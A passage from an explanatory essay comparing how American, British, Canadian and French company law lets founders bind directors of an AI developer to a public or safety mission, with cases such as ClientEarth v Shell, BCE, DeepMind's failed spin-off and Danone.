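These rules would shut out most investors in a giant AI developer. The model act has no equivalent of Delaware's $2 million alternative for listed companies, so an Anthropic shareholder would need to own 2% of her class of shares. Anthropic's trust would qualify because it owns the only share in its class.

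The right of a single director to sue could matter more. If six directors voted to release an AI model without reading the safety report and the seventh objected, the model act would let her ask a judge to make the board consider the public's interests. She would own no part of the claim and might not be re-elected, but she would have seen the board papers, which an outside shareholder has to fight to get.

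Founders could go further and name an outside enforcer, such as a safety institute or a group of former employees. This option would do more to bind an AI developer than any other feature of the model act, because it could give the right to sue to people who care about the mission and have no money at stake. But a company that expects to disappoint such people is unlikely to include it.

The model act has stronger enforcement rules than Delaware's, but its record in court is no better. Nobody appears to have won a benefit enforcement proceeding in a published decision, probably for the same reasons that Delaware has so few cases.

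Some state versions are also hard for a company to weaken. Under Maine's act, a benefit corporation can't use its charter or bylaws to limit or override the act. It can still give up benefit corporation status if the owners of two-thirds of each class of stock agree.

### Britain: purposes other than shareholders' benefit

British directors start from a duty that looks a lot like Delaware's. Section 172 of the Companies Act requires a director to act in the way she believes, in good faith, will best promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", meaning its shareholders. She must also "have regard" to the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment.

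So British directors must consider these groups, whereas American constituency statutes usually only allow directors to do so. But British directors consider these groups as part of working out what will benefit shareholders. The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) call this approach "enlightened shareholder value".

To the extent that a company has purposes other than its members' benefit, section 172(2) requires directors to try to achieve those purposes instead. Charities are one example, but the explanatory notes confirm that any company may have "unselfish" objectives that prevail over its members' interests. Founders can therefore rank a mission above profit without a special type of company or a favorable interpretation of case law.

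Suppose a British AI developer's articles of association, the equivalent of a charter and bylaws, say its main purpose is to make advanced AI safe for the public. If its directors believe a delay costing £3 billion serves that purpose, they must delay. Investors can't complain that the directors put the public first, because that is the company's purpose.

But the obligation depends heavily on what the directors believe. According to the notes, a director decides in good faith what the company's purposes are and, if they are mixed, how far the unselfish ones displace members' benefit. A director of a company with a vague mission and an ordinary business would be nearly as free as a Delaware PBC's director. Precise articles give directors less discretion, because section 171 separately requires them to follow the company's constitution.

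Investors may also find it easier to remove a British company's purpose than a Delaware company's. Shareholders with 75% of the votes cast can normally change the articles without waiting for the board to propose the change, and a simple majority can dismiss a director. Founders can make the purpose harder to change, but they must arrange this in advance.

### ClientEarth's 27 shares

The environmental charity ClientEarth tested how far a British shareholder can challenge directors' priorities. In 2023 the charity, which owned 27 shares in Shell, sued the oil company's eleven directors on Shell's behalf. It argued that their climate strategy was unreasonable, partly because it set no proper interim target for cutting the total emissions from customers' use of Shell's products. It also complained that the directors weren't obeying a Dutch court order to cut the group's emissions by 45% by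 2030. A Dutch appeal court later overturned that order.

British law sets no minimum stake for such a suit, but the shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, a High Court case, Trower (2023) refused permission twice, first on the written documents in May and again after a hearing in July. The Court of Appeal later declined to hear the case.

The test under section 172 is what the director actually believed, so acting on an honest but unreasonable belief is not a breach. Trower wrote that "good faith, not irrationality, is the cornerstone", although a very irrational decision can be evidence of bad faith. He accepted that climate change posed serious risks to Shell, but the charity had looked only at those risks and hadn't explained how the directors went wrong in weighing them against the company's other concerns.

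He also objected to the remedy. ClientEarth wanted an order requiring Shell to adopt a lawful climate strategy, but he thought such an order would be far too imprecise for a judge to supervise. He also thought that a declaration that the directors had broken their duty would serve no legal purpose, and that shareholders could express that view by voting. About 80% of the votes at Shell's 2022 annual meeting had supported its progress on the strategy.

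Finally, because ClientEarth's holding was tiny, the judge thought its real aim was to advance its own climate policy. He accepted that the charity sincerely believed the claim would help Shell, but a shareholder who would never have sued without an outside motive does not meet the legal test of good faith.

Shell had no public mission, so the case doesn't settle what would happen under section 172(2). A safety charity that bought shares in a British AI company with a safety purpose could defend its motives more easily, because its aims and the company's would largely coincide. It would still have to show that the directors weren't honestly pursuing the purpose and ask for an order precise enough to enforce. An order not to release a model before the test the company's articles require might be precise enough, but an order to "develop AI responsibly" almost certainly would not be.

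### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

Google DeepMind might have become the main test of a British mission company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, and its founders later tried to regain independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, and that the talks had failed.

According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, as reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-off. Lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree.

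A purpose clause alone would not have been enough. It would have changed the duties of DeepMind's directors under section 172(2), but Google, as the only shareholder, could have replaced those directors and rewritten the articles. The founders needed Google to give up control, which no British statute requires a parent company to do.

The laboratory's mission therefore still depends on its owner. When Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026, his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). But several engineers told Fortune they feared that the laboratory's long-standing separation from Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026)). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

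DeepMind has not had to raise money from outside investors or prepare for a stock market listing, because Google funds it. Hassabis has said that this spares it from rushed decisions about revenue. As an independent company with $1 billion, it would soon have needed far more, and whoever supplied the money would have wanted some influence.

### Canada: a duty to the company

Under Canadian law, directors do not work for shareholders. The Supreme Court of Canada's *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) concerned a plan to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, in a deal worth about $52 billion. The buyers offered roughly 40% more than the market price, and shareholders cast nearly 98% of their votes in favour. But Bell Canada would have to guarantee about $30 billion of new debt, and its existing bonds would lose about a fifth of their trading value.

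Bondholders argued that the directors had treated them unfairly. They lost at trial, won in Quebec's Court of Appeal and lost again in the Supreme Court of Canada. The Supreme Court reasoned that all three bids for BCE involved a lot of new debt, that the bondholders would still receive every payment they had been promised, and that they could have negotiated better protection when they lent the money.

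The judges said that directors owe their fiduciary duty "to the corporation, and only to the corporation". If the interests of shareholders, lenders and employees conflict, directors must decide what is best for the company "viewed as a good corporate citizen". BCE's lawyers cited *Revlon* to argue that shareholders should prevail over creditors. The court replied that no group's interests automatically come first.

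A Canadian board that delayed a dangerous model would therefore not have to connect the delay to the share price. It would need to believe that waiting was best for the company, and judges defer to any choice within a reasonable range. A 2019 amendment to the *Canada Business Corporations Act* confirms that directors "may consider" groups such as employees, creditors and consumers. *The Canadian Director's Dilemma*, in the Ivey Business Journal, gives the full list, which also includes the environment and the company's long-term interests.

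None of this obliges directors to favour the public. In BCE's case, the flexible duty helped a board that had accepted a deal that was very good for shareholders but bad for lenders.

Canada lets more people go to court. A shareholder with any amount of stock can ask a judge for permission to sue on the company's behalf. Shareholders, creditors, directors and officers can also use the "oppression remedy", which covers unfair treatment even if nobody broke the law. A judge may let any other "proper person" use it too.

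To use the remedy, a claimant must show that she reasonably expected something of the company and that the company unfairly failed to meet that expectation. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that public statements, including a prospectus, can create such an expectation. Someone who lent money to an AI developer because it promised outside safety tests might have a case if the company secretly stopped them. A general promise to benefit humanity would support a much weaker claim, particularly if it came with risk warnings. Bell Canada had said it was committed to a good credit rating, but the bondholders' claim failed because of the company's warnings to investors. The remedy also protects the claimant's own interests, so it is an awkward way to enforce a duty to everyone.

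### France: committees and verifiers

The PACTE law of May 2019 changed the French Civil Code so that every company must consider the social and environmental effects of its business. Dondero (2023) points out in *Le droit français des sociétés depuis la loi PACTE* that the new wording covered millions of companies at once. Managers must still run a company in its own interest, and a judge can't cancel a decision merely because they failed to consider its effects on society.

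PACTE also created the *société à mission*, or mission company, a status somewhat like a PBC that an existing type of company can adopt. The company must state a purpose and specific social and environmental goals in its articles. By July 2021, more than 200 companies had the status, up from 88 at the end of 2020, according to the trade union CFDT (2021).

Two groups check the company's progress. The first is a mission committee, separate from the board, which reports to shareholders every year. According to the text reproduced in French Business Law, the committee can carry out any check it thinks appropriate and must receive the documents it needs. It must include at least one employee, though CFDT complains that the law barely defines employees' role.

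The second is an independent verifier, which must be approved by France's national accreditation body or an equivalent body elsewhere in Europe (Yang Paya and Ziane, 2021). The verifier normally makes its first check within 18 months and then returns at least every two years. Its opinion accompanies the committee's report. A company with fewer than 50 permanent employees can ask for three years between checks.

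This is considerably stricter than the American systems, in which companies assess themselves, but the verifier checks only the goals that the company chose. If a French AI developer promised that an outside laboratory would test every major model before release, the verifier would check whether that had happened. If the developer had promised only to train a million people to use AI, the verifier would check how many people it had trained, not whether its models had been tested.

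Anyone with a legitimate interest, shareholder or not, can go to court if the company breaks the rules or the verifier finds that it has missed a goal. So can the public prosecutor. According to French Business Law's *Article L210-11*, the applicant can ask for an order, backed by a fine if necessary, making the company remove the words "société à mission" from its documents and website. The company can still continue the same conduct without the label.

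### Danone's chief executive

Danone, the maker of yoghurt and bottled water, became a mission company in June 2020, with more than 99% of shareholders' votes in favour. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, had championed the change. The board removed him in March 2021 after investors, including the activist fund Bluebell Capital and the asset manager Artisan Partners, complained about the company's performance and leadership.

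The episode shows that a mission may not protect the people who believe in it. Danone's mission committee could report on the company's goals, but it had no say over who ran the business. Shareholders had just voted almost unanimously for the mission, but they were still free to demand better returns.

Faber's departure is weak evidence that investors destroyed the mission, however, because Danone kept its status and its goals after he left. His critics also had ordinary complaints, such as weak sales compared with competitors and one man holding both top jobs. Selling healthier food also fits Danone's business fairly well, so the company never had to make a choice as severe as giving up its most profitable product for the public's sake. An AI developer whose chief executive was as exposed to investors might face that choice every time it trained a model.

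### Could a developer move to avoid stricter rules?

Moving a company's headquarters would not change its directors' duties, which depend on where it is incorporated. Trower applied this rule to Shell. The Dutch order might bind the company, but only English law determined the duties its directors owed it. American courts apply the same rule to companies incorporated in other states.

Changing where a company is incorporated would usually make a difference. Suppose a developer starts as a benefit corporation under the model act, with a charter that puts safety first and lets a research institute sue. It can convert into an ordinary Delaware company, and lose both protections, if two-thirds of each class of stock agree. If a legislature imposed such rules on unwilling developers, they could incorporate elsewhere, a problem Laster raised in *McRitchie*.

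A company can't escape laws about its conduct so easily. A court where it does business can still hear a claim over a dangerous product or a misleading statement, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

Founders who want stricter rules can get many of them without leaving Delaware. A PBC's charter can already require an outside standard or an independent laboratory's approval, and a separate contract could let a nonprofit sue if the company ignored the laboratory. But these protections would also need a supermajority clause that covers mergers and conversions.
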